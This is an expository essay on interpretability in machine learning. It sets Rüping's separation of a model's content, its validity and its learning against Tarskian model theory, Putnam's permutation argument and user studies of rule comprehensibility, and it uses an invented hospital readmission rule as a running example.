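# Interpretability in machine learning: understanding a model, why it is true, and how it was learned

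## Three questions about a learned model

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which people can understand the models that computers learn from data. A model is a rule, a formula or a large network of numbers that takes a description of a case, such as a patient, a loan application or a photograph, and returns a prediction about it. Some models are short enough to write on an index card, but others contain billions of numbers, and people can't understand these larger models by reading the numbers one by one.

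People want to understand models for practical reasons, several of which Bibal and Frénay (2016) collected from the literature in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations*. Doctors won't accept a diagnosis unless they understand the reasoning behind it, experts can spot an anomaly in a model only if they can interpret the model, and in some countries the law requires a bank that refuses credit to give clear reasons. A model can also be a source of knowledge if people can interpret it.

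But "understanding" a model can mean several things. A doctor may know exactly what a model predicts for every patient without knowing why the predictions are right or how a computer learned the model from hospital records. *Learning Interpretable Models* (Rüping, 2006), a doctoral thesis in computer science at the University of Dortmund, distinguishes these kinds of understanding in a single sentence. Following the distinction requires a rough idea of how a machine learns.

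### Learning from examples

Rüping wrote mainly about supervised learning, the most basic and widespread form of machine learning. It starts from a set of examples, each pairing an observation with a label, the right answer for that observation. In a physics example from *Machine Learning* (Duarte, Seljak and Terao, 2025), the observation is a list of energy readings from a particle detector's sensors, and the label is the particle that left them, either an electron or a proton. In an everyday example from *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025), the observation is a student's average homework grade, and the label is whether the student passed the final exam.

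Learning also needs a space of candidate models, often called the hypothesis space. For the students, it might contain every rule of the form "predict a pass if the average is above $t$", one for each threshold $t$. Someone has to choose this space before learning begins, usually from knowledge of the subject, and the computer can only return a model from it.

Comparing candidate models requires a loss, which is a number for how bad each mistake is. The simplest is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Other losses treat some mistakes as worse than others. Seldin imagines a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire costs 1,500 times as much as a false alarm, so a good alarm should go off even when the evidence of fire is fairly weak.

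Write $h$ for a candidate, $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $i$-th of $n$ examples and $\ell$ for the loss. There are two averages to keep apart:

$$\hat L(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(h(x_i), y_i), \qquad L(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(h(x), y)].$$

The training error is the average loss on the examples at hand, and the expected loss is the average over new cases from the same source. People care about the expected loss, but a computer can calculate only the training error. A learning algorithm takes the examples and returns one candidate, typically one with a low training error. Rüping uses the word "model" only for this returned candidate, which helps distinguish it from the algorithm that produced it.

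Picking the candidate with the lowest training error is unreliable because it favours whichever model happened to suit those particular examples. The chosen model's training error therefore tends to understate its error on new examples. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each archer shoot once. If the line-up includes enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. Rüping gives the extreme case of a learner that memorises every training example and guesses at random on everything else, which has zero training error but is useless. This failure is called overfitting.

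The remedy is a held-out test, which measures a model's errors on data that played no part in choosing it. A researcher who tests one model, dislikes the result, tests another on the same data and keeps the better of the two has broken this condition, because they used the test data to choose the model. As Seldin points out, calling the data a "test set" does not correct the error estimate.

Neural networks are one family of candidates among many, and the one that makes interpretability hard. A network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice of function keeps positive sums as they are and replaces negative ones with zero. For a whole layer, with $W$ for the weights, $b$ for the biases and $\sigma$ for the nonlinear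 function, this is

$$a^{(l)} = \sigma\big(W^{(l)} a^{(l-1)} + b^{(l)}\big),$$

where $a^{(l)}$ is the list of numbers that layer $l$ hands on to the next. Training usually proceeds by gradient descent: the algorithm works out which small change to each weight and bias would lower the training error, makes the changes, and repeats.

After training, the weights stay fixed while the outputs of the neurons vary with the input. The outputs of the neurons between the input and the final layer are the network's internal activations, and *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) treats the full list of them as its internal representation of that input. For example, a hypothetical neuron might take a patient's number of hospital admissions and age, with weights 2 and 0.1 and a bias of −10. For a 74-year-old with three admissions, the sum is 6 + 7.4 − 10, so the activation is 3.4. For a 40-year-old with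 none, the sum is −6, and the activation is zero. We can follow every step of this calculation without learning whether 3.4 represents frailty, risk, or nothing that has a name.

### One invented rule

Anyone can read the following model, an invented rule of the kind a hospital might well use: *if a patient had at least two admissions last year and is over 70, predict readmission within 30 days; otherwise, predict no readmission*. Suppose the learning algorithm chose from 45 rules of this form, with a minimum of one to five admissions and an age limit from 50 to 90 in steps of five. It picked the rule that made the fewest mistakes on the records of past patients. The hospital then tested this rule on 500 held-out patients, and it was wrong on 60 of them, or 12%.

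One question is about the rule's content, meaning how things would be if the rule were true. A nurse can understand this without training in statistics. The rule predicts that a 74-year-old with three admissions will be readmitted within the month, and that a 69-year-old with ten admissions will not. The second prediction looks odd, and she can object to it without knowing where the rule came from or how it did in the test.

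Before asking why the invented rule is true, we need to check whether it is true, and its 12% error rate, or 60 mistakes in 500 patients, means little on its own. *Performance of Machine Learning Models in Predicting 30-Day General Medicine Readmissions*, an Australian study, reports that 19.1% of general medical patients returned within 30 days. For similar patients, always predicting "no readmission" would produce about 95 mistakes in 500, so 60 is a real improvement. *Predicting 30-Day Readmission After Stroke*, a systematic review, puts the share at roughly one in eight for stroke patients. For them, always predicting "no readmission" would produce 62 or 63 mistakes in 500, so the invented rule would be barely better.

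Suppose the rule does beat it comfortably. The hospital then has good evidence that the rule is mostly right, but doesn't know why. Old people with repeated admissions may tend to be frail and have several illnesses at once, or the hospital may send them home too early. The count of 60 errors fits both explanations equally well, and the difference matters a lot to anyone who wants to reduce readmissions.

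The algorithm arrived at the rule by counting the mistakes made by each of 45 candidates and keeping the one with the fewest. This procedure explains things about the rule that its content and its success do not. For example, the age limit is 70 rather than 72 because no candidate used 72. If the hospital had counted a missed readmission as ten times worse than a needless follow-up call, the same records might have produced a rule with lower limits. A programmer could know the whole procedure before seeing any patient records, and so before there was a rule to understand.

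With a neural network trained on the same records, the main difficulty is understanding what the model has learned. The held-out test works exactly as before. The training procedure takes more explaining than a count over 45 rules, though a textbook can state its basic step in one line. But the nurse can no longer understand the model by reading it. She can enter one patient at a time and note the prediction, which doesn't tell her what the network predicts in general or how its weights and activations relate to patients.

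### Rüping's passage

Rüping discusses understanding in about a paragraph near the start of his thesis. He starts with two dictionary senses of "understand", "to grasp the meaning of" something and "to grasp the reasonableness of" something or someone. He then turns to formal logic, where an interpretation maps a formal construct to the entities and relations it represents. On this view, a person understands a formal construct if she can relate it to the corresponding things and propositions in the real world and reason about what follows.

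Both halves of that condition apply to the readmission rule. Relating the rule to the world means knowing whether a day visit counts as an "admission" and whether "last year" is the calendar year or the twelve months before discharge. Reasoning about what follows from it means being able to derive the odd case of the 69-year-old. Someone who could recite the rule but do neither of these things would not understand it.

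Rüping warns against confusing the understandability of a model with the understandability of why it is true, or of how an algorithm induced it from data (that is, generalised from examples). He calls why a model is true a question of the model's validity, and how it was induced a question of the understandability of the learning algorithm. "Validity" here concerns whether a model is true of its subject, not whether an argument is logically valid.

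His example is the sentence "rhinoceroses can fly". It is very easy to understand. Its words refer to certain wild animals and their properties, and a reader can draw conclusions from it, for instance about the safety of aircraft. But hardly anybody would believe it, and it is hard to see how anybody could have come up with it.

The rhinoceros example is enough to show that a person can understand content without accepting it or knowing its origin. It is less useful for showing that a person can understand a model without knowing why it is true, because the rhinoceros sentence is false. The readmission rule is a better example of this, since it is right about most patients and a nurse can understand it completely without knowing why it works. The rhinoceros example also gives no reason to think that a person could know why a model is true without knowing its content, which would seem strange.

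Rüping quotes the dictionary's second sense, grasping the reasonableness of something, but builds only on the other. The second sense is close to what he goes on to exclude, since finding a claim reasonable is a good part of the way to believing it. He also treats "why the model is true" and "the validity of the model" as the same question, although they are different. The test result of 60 errors in 500 is evidence about whether the rule is true, but it tells us almost nothing about why.

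### What later writers kept

Two papers from 2016 used different parts of the passage. Condry (2016), in *Meaningful Models*, repeated the definition of interpretation as a mapping and applied it to the psychology of concepts. For Condry, a word gets its meaning when a mind maps it onto a set of features. "Tree" means nothing to a person who knows no English, because they have no features to attach to it, while a native speaker will even notice that it is closely related to "forest". Condry therefore advises putting a model's output in terms its audience already knows, so that users will more readily trust it and use it.

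Condry left out the warning, which would have been useful there. Familiar wording may well help a manager understand what a model predicts. It could also lead the manager to trust the model, even though the wording doesn't make the model more accurate.

Bibal and Frénay keep part of Rüping's warning. They cite him as saying that a model's interpretability does not depend on whether the process that generated it is understandable. But in the next sentence, again citing Rüping, they divide interpretability into accuracy, understandability and efficiency. In his thesis, these were three connected and sometimes competing goals for the project as a whole. Making them parts of interpretability brings accuracy back into the concept, and accuracy is closely related to validity, which Rüping had told readers to keep separate from understanding. His thesis partly supports their division, since he also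 remarks that interpretability is meaningful only in relation to validity.

Rüping used "accuracy" to mean how close the chosen model comes to the best possible one. The borrowed term changed meaning again in *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), which credits the three goals to Rüping and takes its reading of accuracy from Bibal and Frénay. There, the word refers to a connection between an explanation and the prediction it explains, so an explanation can be accurate even when the prediction is wrong.

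*ML Interpretability* (2022) makes a distinction similar to one of Rüping's. It separates understanding *of* a model from understanding something about the world *with* a model, and it deals only with the first, setting aside whether the model captures the world faithfully. The nurse who can work out the rule's prediction for any patient understands the model. A researcher who studies the rule to find out why old people return to hospital wants to understand the world with it, which requires the rule to be true.

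## Interpretation in formal logic

Rüping took his account of understanding from logic, where "interpretation" has an exact definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* introduces the idea with the sentence "He is killing all of them". This is neither true nor false until somebody adds that "he" is Alfonso Arblaster and "them" means the pigeons in his loft. The added information is an interpretation. It specifies which object "he" refers to and which objects "all" covers, so the sentence is true if Alfonso is killing all the pigeons in his loft and false if he isn't.

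### Structures and truth

A formal language consists of a set of symbols and a grammar for building sentences from them. The grammar doesn't depend on what the symbols mean, so a computer can check whether a string of symbols is a sentence by its form alone.

In first-order logic, the standard system, the logical symbols always have the same meaning. They include "not" ($\neg$), "and" ($\wedge$), "if … then" ($\to$), "if and only if" ($\leftrightarrow$), "for all" ($\forall$) and "there is" ($\exists$). The non-logical symbols have no fixed meaning. They are constants, which name single objects; predicates, which stand for properties or relations; and function symbols, such as $+$.

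A structure supplies the missing meanings. It consists of a domain $D$, which is a set of objects, and an interpretation function $I$. The function assigns an object in $D$ to each constant, a set of objects to each one-place predicate, a set of pairs to each two-place predicate such as "is heavier than", and an operation on the objects in $D$ to each function symbol. A predicate is assigned only a set, so if the red things in the domain are exactly the round things, "red" and "round" get the same assignment.

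The logician Alfred Tarski showed in 1933 how to work out the truth of any sentence from these assignments. Let $s$ pick an object for each variable, and let $t^s$ be the object that the term $t$ stands for. Then, for a structure $\mathcal{M}$,

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{M},s \vDash P(t_1,\dots,t_n) &\iff (t_1^s,\dots,t_n^s)\in I(P)\\
\mathcal{M},s \vDash \neg\varphi &\iff \mathcal{M},s \nvDash \varphi\\
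\mathcal{M},s \vDash \varphi\wedge\psi &\iff \mathcal{M},s \vDash \varphi \text{ and } \mathcal{M},s \vDash \psi\\
\mathcal{M},s \vDash \varphi\to\psi &\iff \mathcal{M},s \nvDash \varphi \text{ or } \mathcal{M},s \vDash \psi\\
\mathcal{M},s \vDash \forall x\,\varphi &\iff \mathcal{M},s[x\mapsto d] \vDash \varphi \text{ for every } d\in D
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\vDash$ means "makes true", and $s[x\mapsto d]$ is $s$ changed so that $x$ stands for $d$. The clause for $\exists$ is the same as the last one, with "some" in place of "every". These clauses reduce the truth of any sentence, however long, to questions about which objects belong to which sets.

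A sentence $\varphi$ is a logical consequence of a set of sentences $T$ if every structure that makes all of $T$ true also makes $\varphi$ true. Tarski proposed a similar definition in 1936. Because this definition of consequence covers every structure, whether $\varphi$ follows from $T$ can't depend on what the non-logical symbols mean.

Logicians call a structure that makes a sentence true a "model" of that sentence. In machine learning, the model is the rule or network that needs interpreting, so the two usages are nearly opposite. Using "structure" for the logical sense avoids the confusion.

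### The readmission rule as a sentence

In first-order logic, the hospital's readmission rule becomes

$$\forall x\,\big(R(x)\leftrightarrow (A(x)\wedge O(x))\big).$$

The domain is the 500 held-out patients. Let $I(A)$ be the set of patients with at least two admissions last year, $I(O)$ the set of patients over 70, and $I(R)$ the set who returned within 30 days.

To write this down, we have to decide what "last year" means. Consider a 75-year-old discharged in June 2026 who had two earlier admissions, in February and March 2025. If "last year" is the previous calendar year, she belongs to $I(A)$ and the rule predicts that she will return. If it is the twelve months before discharge, she doesn't belong to $I(A)$ and the rule predicts that she won't. The two readings give the same sentence different interpretation functions.

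A single exception makes a "for all" sentence false. The rule was wrong about 60 of these patients, so the sentence is false under either reading of "last year", even though the rule was right about the other 440. Tarski's definition does not cover whether a rule is mostly true, which is what a hospital wants to know.

Suppose instead that $I(R)$ is the set of patients for whom the rule *predicts* readmission. The sentence is then true of all 500, but only because it describes how the rule works. A nurse who objects that the rule is wrong about the 69-year-old with ten admissions is using the original interpretation, in which $I(R)$ is the set of patients who actually come back.

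If $m$ names a patient, then $R(m)$ is a logical consequence of the rule together with $A(m)$ and $O(m)$. It does not follow from the rule and the facts that $m$ is 74 and had three admissions, because nothing in the symbols connects 74 with $O$ or three with $A$. The missing premises are that 74 is more than 70 and that three is at least two, and the nurse supplies them without noticing. Logicians have long known about such gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a 13th-century example from Peter of Spain, "There is a father. Therefore there is a child", which is a good argument only for someone who knows how fathers and children are related.

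### A rhinoceros, a sparrow and a stone

Rüping's flying rhinoceroses fit into a very small structure. Let the domain contain one rhinoceros, one sparrow and one stone. The constant "Clara" names the rhinoceros, the predicate $H$ ("is a rhinoceros") gets the set containing only the rhinoceros, and $F$ ("flies") gets the set containing only the sparrow. "All rhinoceroses fly" is

$$\forall x\,(H(x)\to F(x)).$$

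We apply Tarski's clauses to each object. The sparrow and the stone are not in $I(H)$, so they satisfy the conditional automatically. The rhinoceros is in $I(H)$ but not in $I(F)$, so it does not satisfy the conditional, and the sentence is false. We could work this out only because the sentence has a definite meaning, namely that it is true in exactly those structures where everything in $I(H)$ is also in $I(F)$.

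Knowing which sentences are true is not enough to recover what the words stand for. If we replace the rhinoceros with the sparrow, the sparrow with the stone, and the stone with the rhinoceros wherever they appear in an interpretation, the words stand for different things but the same sentences are true.

| Symbol | Original assignment | New assignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Clara" | the rhinoceros | the sparrow |
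| $H$, "is a rhinoceros" | the rhinoceros | the sparrow |
| $F$, "flies" | the sparrow | the stone |

"Clara is a rhinoceros" is still true, because the sparrow is in the new set for $H$. "All rhinoceroses fly" is still false, because the sparrow is not in the new set for $F$. "Something flies" is still true, because the stone is in that set. There are six ways to rearrange three objects, counting the one that leaves them where they are. Each gives a different interpretation here, and all six make exactly the same sentences true.

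The general argument is short. Let $\pi$ be any rearrangement of the domain, and define a new interpretation function $I'$ by

$$I'(c)=\pi(I(c)),\qquad I'(P)=\{(\pi(d_1),\dots,\pi(d_n)) : (d_1,\dots,d_n)\in I(P)\}.$$

Objects belong to the old set for $P$ exactly when their replacements belong to the new one, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. "Not", "and" and "if" depend only on the truth values of their parts, and "for all" still covers the same domain, so every sentence built from these keeps its truth value too. Function symbols work in the same way.

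A few relations stay the same however we rearrange the objects. Identity, for example, still pairs each object with itself. Hilary Putnam, the philosopher who made the permutation argument famous, overlooked this in a theorem he stated in 1981. In *Note on a Theorem of Putnam's*, the mathematician Barr credits Ed Keenan with the counterexample, which is identity on a domain of two objects. Barr shows that a few sentences are enough to determine identity on any finite domain, and that Putnam's theorem holds for infinite domains. The exception for identity doesn't extend to "rhinoceros" or "flies", which apply to some objects and not others.

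Similarly, an analyst given the hospital's spreadsheet without its column headings can still test the rule "column 12 is 1 if and only if column 4 is at least 2 and column 9 is above 70". She can count the 60 exceptions without knowing that the rows are patients, and further tests on the same spreadsheet would not tell her that.

### Putnam's argument and Lewis's reply

*The Limits of Realism* (Button, 2013) traces versions of the permutation argument back to Gottlob Frege in 1893. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, used this kind of reasoning against what he called metaphysical realism. On this view, the world is independent of our theories, and even an ideal theory that fits every possible observation might be false.

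Putnam asked what could make one interpretation of our language the intended one. Our theories alone can't, since many interpretations make them true, and he argued that adding all our observations doesn't help. Some interpretation will still take "cat" to mean dogs and "dog" to mean cats, with every other word adjusted to match. If an interpretation only has to fit our theories and observations to be the intended one, an ideal theory is bound to be true, and the realist's worry that it might be false no longer makes sense.

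The natural reply is that cats, not dogs, cause people to use the word "cat". Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is just more theory, because we can reinterpret the word "causes" along with all the others.

Putnam thought it was a mistake to imagine a language whose use we have completely described but which still lacks an interpretation. "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can," he wrote. In his view, to understand a sentence is to know how to verify it, and a person who can do this doesn't also need to choose among structures. He therefore didn't conclude that nobody knows what "cat" means.

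Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, gave what became the main reply. If the constraint on interpretation is causal, then whatever "cat" refers to must actually cause our uses of the word. An interpretation that assigns dogs to "cat" violates this constraint, even if it also reinterprets "causes" so that the sentence "cats cause our uses of 'cat'" comes out true.

Lewis himself preferred a different constraint. He held that the correct interpretation favours, as far as possible, natural classes, whose members share a real similarity, as silver things do, over arbitrary ones. This would not help much with the rhinoceros, the sparrow and the stone, because a set containing one sparrow is no more arbitrary than a set containing one rhinoceros. A causal constraint works better here, since people learned the word "rhinoceros" from rhinoceroses, or from other people who had. Button notes that the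 causal constraint fails for things without causes or effects, such as numbers, and to him Lewis's confidence in natural classes sounds like an article of faith.

Lewis's distinction between meeting a constraint and having a true theory about it seems right, whichever constraint turns out to be correct. The philosopher Raatikainen reports that most commentators find Putnam's original arguments unconvincing. Lewis, however, accepts the formal result and looks for the mapping outside the language. For the hospital's spreadsheet, the mapping comes from the clerks who counted admissions and typed the totals into column 4. Nobody kept a record like this for the internal activations of a neural network, so researchers have to find out in other ways what, if anything, the activations stand for.

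### Patients or numbers

The definition of a structure does not require the domain to contain things like patients. We can also interpret the readmission sentence in a structure whose domain is the whole numbers, where $A$ is the even numbers, $O$ the multiples of three and $R$ the multiples of six. The sentence is then about numbers instead of hospitals, and it is true without exception because a number is a multiple of six exactly when it is even and a multiple of three.

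In *Introduction to Semantics* (1942), Rudolf Carnap distinguished descriptive interpretations from logical, or mathematical, ones. An interpretation is descriptive if at least one undefined symbol stands for a particular object or an observable property, and logical otherwise. The version about patients is descriptive, and the version about multiples of six is logical. A descriptive interpretation may still contain some mathematics. If we wrote the rule with the numerals 2 and 70, they would stand for numbers even though other symbols stood for patients and their ages.

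Rüping asks for a relation to things in the real world, which means a descriptive interpretation. This restriction matters because logical interpretations are easy to find. Button explains that, by the completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in an ordinary formal language is true under some interpretation whose domain contains only whole numbers. If any interpretation were enough, every consistent rule would count as interpreted and true.

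### Translating one theory into another

Logicians also use "interpretability" for a relation between two theories. Tarski introduced this relation in 1953 in *Undecidable Theories*, written with Andrzej Mostowski and Raphael Robinson. Roughly, a theory $T$ is interpretable in a theory $S$ if we can translate the language of $T$ into the language of $S$, keeping the logical form of each sentence, so that $S$ proves the translation of every theorem of $T$.

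The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the technique by building the integers, which include negative numbers, out of the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, which don't. The trick is to represent an integer by a pair $(a,b)$, thought of as $a-b$. Two pairs represent the same integer when

$$(a,b)\sim(c,d)\iff a+d=b+c,$$

which uses only addition of natural numbers. So (1, 3) and (0, 2) both represent −2, since 1 + 2 = 3 + 0. With a similar definition for adding pairs, we can translate any first-order statement about adding integers into one about natural numbers.

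This notion fits the common practice in machine learning of replacing a complex model with a simpler surrogate. Suppose an analyst fits a three-line rule to imitate a neural network's predictions about readmission. She has related one formal construct to another, not to patients. If the rule were interpretable in a full description of the network, every consequence of the rule would, after translation, be provable from that description. The reverse need not hold, because the network might have behaviour that the rule leaves out.

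Real surrogates seldom meet this standard. A rule that matches the network on 95% of patients implies false statements about the network's output for the other 5%, so no translation of this kind exists. Philosophers of science had a similar difficulty when they used Tarski's relation to define the reduction of one scientific theory to another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, real reductions are generally much subtler than the definition allows.

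Even with a perfect translation, a person who reads the surrogate still has to know what $A$, $O$ and $R$ stand for. The surrogate helps her because it is short and she already knows the descriptive interpretation of its symbols.

### A definition from 2026

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, tried to build a general theory of interpretable models on the logician's pairing of symbols with meanings. They define interpretability relative to a user who has a vocabulary of concepts, a way of assigning values to them, and limited time and computing power. A model is interpretable for this user if it meets three conditions:

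- The model and the user agree on what each concept means.
- The prediction depends only on those shared concepts, so that changing the background of a photograph can't change the prediction if it leaves the concepts alone.
- The model combines the concepts in ways the user can reason about, for instance by adding them up with fixed weights.

Their account of meaning differs from Tarski's. For them, the meaning of "red" for a person lies in the changes that make her judge an object redder. If $c^{h}(z)$ is the person's score for an object $z$ and $c(z)$ is the model's, agreement requires that for every change $g$,

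$$c^{h}(g.z)>c^{h}(z)\ \Rightarrow\ c(g.z)>c(z).$$

The size of the increase doesn't matter, only the direction.

This lets researchers test agreement. Barbiero and colleagues took an image of a handwritten digit, made a series of increasingly red copies, and had three models that handle both images and text compare the copies in pairs. The three resulting rankings disagreed with each other in most cases and were far from the true order. Two of the models, Moondream2 and Qwen2, sometimes changed their answer when the order of the two images was swapped. Yet Moondream2's internal representations contained enough information to recover the correct ranking by matching each image to the nearest of a set of examples already sorted by redness.

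The definition requires more than matching truth values, since it concerns what happens when an object changes. Researchers often can't make that change themselves, in which case the paper treats any two objects in the data as a "before" and an "after". If bigger apples in the data are always heavier, a model that tracks weight will pass the test for "size". This is a milder version of the permuted rhinoceros problem, and collecting more apples of the same kind won't solve it.

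The conditions can also conflict. Steerling-8B is a language model built around some 33,000 labelled concepts, and Barbiero and colleagues found that its predictions depend almost entirely on about 500 of them. They admit that 500 is still too many for a person to inspect, but cutting the number to 16 made the predictions worse. In small language models they trained themselves, a version restricted to its concepts was more than ten times worse than an ordinary model on perplexity, a standard measure of error in predicting text. Adding a component that uses information outside the concepts closed most of the gap. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. But a user of the improved model understands only the part that uses the concepts, so some of the trade-off seems to remain.

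### Mappings that nobody grasps

Barbiero and colleagues needed their third condition because, as they point out, a rule with a thousand conditions joined by "and" can be well defined even though no human could make sense of it. Each condition in the rule has its set of patients, and Tarski's clauses determine whether the whole rule is true without reference to a reader. Putnam had already separated the mapping from anyone's knowledge of it in *Realism and Reason* (1977). He wrote that the metaphysical realist needs a definite relation between words and pieces of the world, whether or not understanding a language consists in knowing that relation.

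Rüping called human mental capabilities "in some ways astonishingly limited", and his definition requires a person who can relate the construct to the world and reason about what follows. People have these abilities to different degrees, but a structure exists whether or not anyone has them. Suppose the hospital keeps a file that fully defines $A$, $O$ and $R$, but everyone who has read it has left. The rule still has its interpretation and is still wrong about the same 60 patients, but nobody on the ward could say what it predicts.

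## Understanding what a model says

A nurse who has never seen the hospital's file of definitions can still follow the readmission rule by writing down $R$ whenever a patient has $A$ and $O$. She will get every prediction right without knowing what she has predicted. A colleague who has read the file but can't combine its definitions will know what each letter stands for and still be unable to say what the rule predicts for a particular patient.

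Rüping requires a person to be able to relate a model to real things and to reason about what follows from it. Philosophers have written about both abilities, while experimenters have mostly tested the reasoning.

### Truth conditions and foresight

Ludwig Wittgenstein held in the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1921) that to understand a proposition is to know what is the case if it is true. He added that a person can therefore understand a proposition without knowing whether it is true. A nurse who understands the readmission rule knows that, if it had no exceptions, the records would show every patient over 70 with at least two admissions returning within 30 days, and nobody else doing so.

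In the 1960s Donald Davidson built a theory of meaning on this idea. Tarski had used the meanings of words to define truth, but Davidson took truth as already understood and used clauses like Tarski's to state what each sentence means by giving the conditions under which it is true.

A statement of the conditions can be correct but useless. "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green, because both are true, but nobody could learn the meaning of "snow is white" from that. Similarly, if the readmission rule happened to flag all the third-floor patients and no others, "the rule flags third-floor patients" would be correct for all 500 patients but wouldn't help anyone work out whether the rule would flag the next one. To understand the rule, a person has to know what it predicts for cases that have not come up.

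Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks (2005) proposed a test of roughly this ability for scientific theories. According to *ML Interpretability*, their test counts a theory as intelligible to people to the extent that they can anticipate its qualitative consequences without calculating. For example, anyone who pictures a gas as moving molecules can see that heating it in a sealed container will raise the pressure, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often.

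The readmission rule passes this test easily. The nurse can see that raising the age limit to 80 would flag fewer patients, and that an extra admission can never turn a "yes" into a "no". She can't anticipate any of the neural network's predictions, so it fails. Whether a model passes also depends on who is reading it, since a statistician may immediately see what an equation implies when a nurse can't.

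### Understanding a false theory

Philosophers use "objectual understanding" to mean understanding a whole subject or system, such as a steam engine or a country's tax law. They contrast it with understanding why one particular fact is true. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2019) applies this contrast to machine learning. Understanding why a bank's model refused one applicant differs from objectual understanding of the model, which requires a grasp of how it works.

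Philosophers disagree about whether understanding has to rest on truths. Explanation has traditionally required them. Páez notes that if false theories could explain, we would have to accept the explanations of the phlogiston theory, which held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. Some philosophers require only that the central claims behind an understanding be true. Catherine Elgin requires even less, and argues that science needs certain "felicitous falsehoods", such as idealised models.

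This dispute is mainly about understanding the world through a theory. People can still understand the theory itself. A historian of chemistry, for example, can understand the phlogiston theory well. She can explain that, according to the theory, a candle goes out in a closed jar because the air has absorbed all the phlogiston it can hold. She can also see that the theory implies a metal should lose weight when it burns, although it actually gains weight. Her beliefs about the theory are true even though the theory is false. Chemists needed the same understanding to notice that the metals' weight gain was a problem for the theory.

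Páez concludes that the best way to gain an objectual understanding of an opaque network is through a simpler approximation, which need not be faithful to the network in every respect. But the goal here is to understand the network itself, so the difficulty with imperfect surrogates still applies.

### Counting a reader's mistakes

Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, give a definition of comprehensibility that researchers can measure. One model is more comprehensible than another, for a given task, if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases drawn at random. Write $m(x)$ for the model's prediction and $u_m(x)$ for the answer of a person who is trying to apply the model. The quantity to compare is then

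$$E(m) = P\big(u_m(x) \neq m(x)\big).$$

This has the same form as the expected loss of a model, but it compares the person with the model instead of the model with the world. A model can therefore be perfectly comprehensible and badly wrong. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a rule that the temperature rises on odd-numbered days and falls on even-numbered ones. The rule is wrong, but anyone who knows the date can apply it without a mistake.

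The definition comes from experiments by Schmid and colleagues (2017) and Muggleton and colleagues (2018) on rules that a computer had learned in the form of logic programs. They counted people's mistakes, timed how long people took to inspect a rule, and asked them to give it a meaningful name. Naming is a useful measure because someone who recognises "parent of a parent" as "grandparent" has related the rule to something she knows. Muggleton and colleagues found that people couldn't work out a relational rule from examples, but could apply it correctly once they saw the computer's definition.

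The form of a model also affects how well people apply it. Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, decision trees and two kinds of written rules, and people were most accurate, fastest and most confident with the tables.

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, ran a larger comparison with 340 people. They trained one neural network to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous and another to classify wines as high or low quality, each from six attributes. They then approximated each network with a small decision tree and with a list of weights, which people multiply by the attributes and add up. Each participant saw trees, weights or a mixture of both, and predicted the network's answer in 40 cases, sometimes with the approximation on screen and sometimes from memory. The two answers were equally common, so guessing would score 50%.

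With the tree on screen, people matched the network on 78.7% of the mushrooms and 74.8% of the wines, but from memory they scored only 63.9% on both. The weights were easier to remember. People who had learned them scored 72.3% on the wines from memory, and having them on screen made no significant difference. But on the mushrooms, people with the weights on screen scored 65.6%, worse than those with the tree on screen. Neither form was more comprehensible in general, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest this is partly because the mushroom data are less linear.

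These scores understate how well people followed what they saw. The approximations agreed with the networks on only 90% of the cases, so a person who applied the tree perfectly would score 90%. If someone follows the tree a fraction $p$ of the time, and slips equally often whether or not the tree is right about the network, the expected score is

$$0.9\,p + 0.1\,(1-p).$$

A score of 78.7% then corresponds to following the tree only about 86% of the time, even though the trees had at most three questions in a row and the participants had passed a screening test that excluded another 300 people.

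The participants then had the much harder task of changing one attribute of a case so that the network's prediction flipped. On the wines, they succeeded 43.6% of the time with weights and 26.8% with trees. Some of the failures were probably not the participants' fault, because an approximation that matches the network on 90% of cases can be much less reliable about which changes would flip its predictions. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated the participants' reasoning, moving a wine just past a threshold in the tree often failed to change the network's prediction, because the network's threshold was elsewhere.

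One weakness of this kind of test as a measure of understanding is that it measures reasoning but not whether students can relate the model to real things. In a preliminary round with 24 students, Bin Rawshan and colleagues replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that prior knowledge wouldn't affect the answers. That was sensible for their purposes, but it means a student could get everything right without knowing that the question was about poison.

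Drawing cases at random can also inflate scores. If the readmission rule flags one patient in ten, a nurse who ignores it and always answers "no" will agree with it 90% of the time. Using equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases, as in the mushroom and wine experiment, fixes this.

Results also depend heavily on what participants are asked. Participants in *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) read models of loan decisions and fraud in four forms: an equation and three simplified rules. They correctly identified how a stated condition affected the prediction in 92% to 100% of their answers. That task is easier than applying the whole model, so the high scores don't show that these models were easier to understand than the trees and weights.

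Their preferences varied far more than their scores. People in finance and risk chose a "directional" rule in 57% of assessments, whereas AI researchers chose forms based on points in 72%. Asking people which version they prefer is therefore a poor way to check whether they understand it.

### Readable in different ways

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton separated two properties that people often have in mind when they call a model transparent. A model is *simulatable* if a person can take a case and work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is *decomposable* if each input, parameter and step has a meaning that a person can state. (Lipton also discussed the transparency of the learning algorithm, which is a separate matter.)

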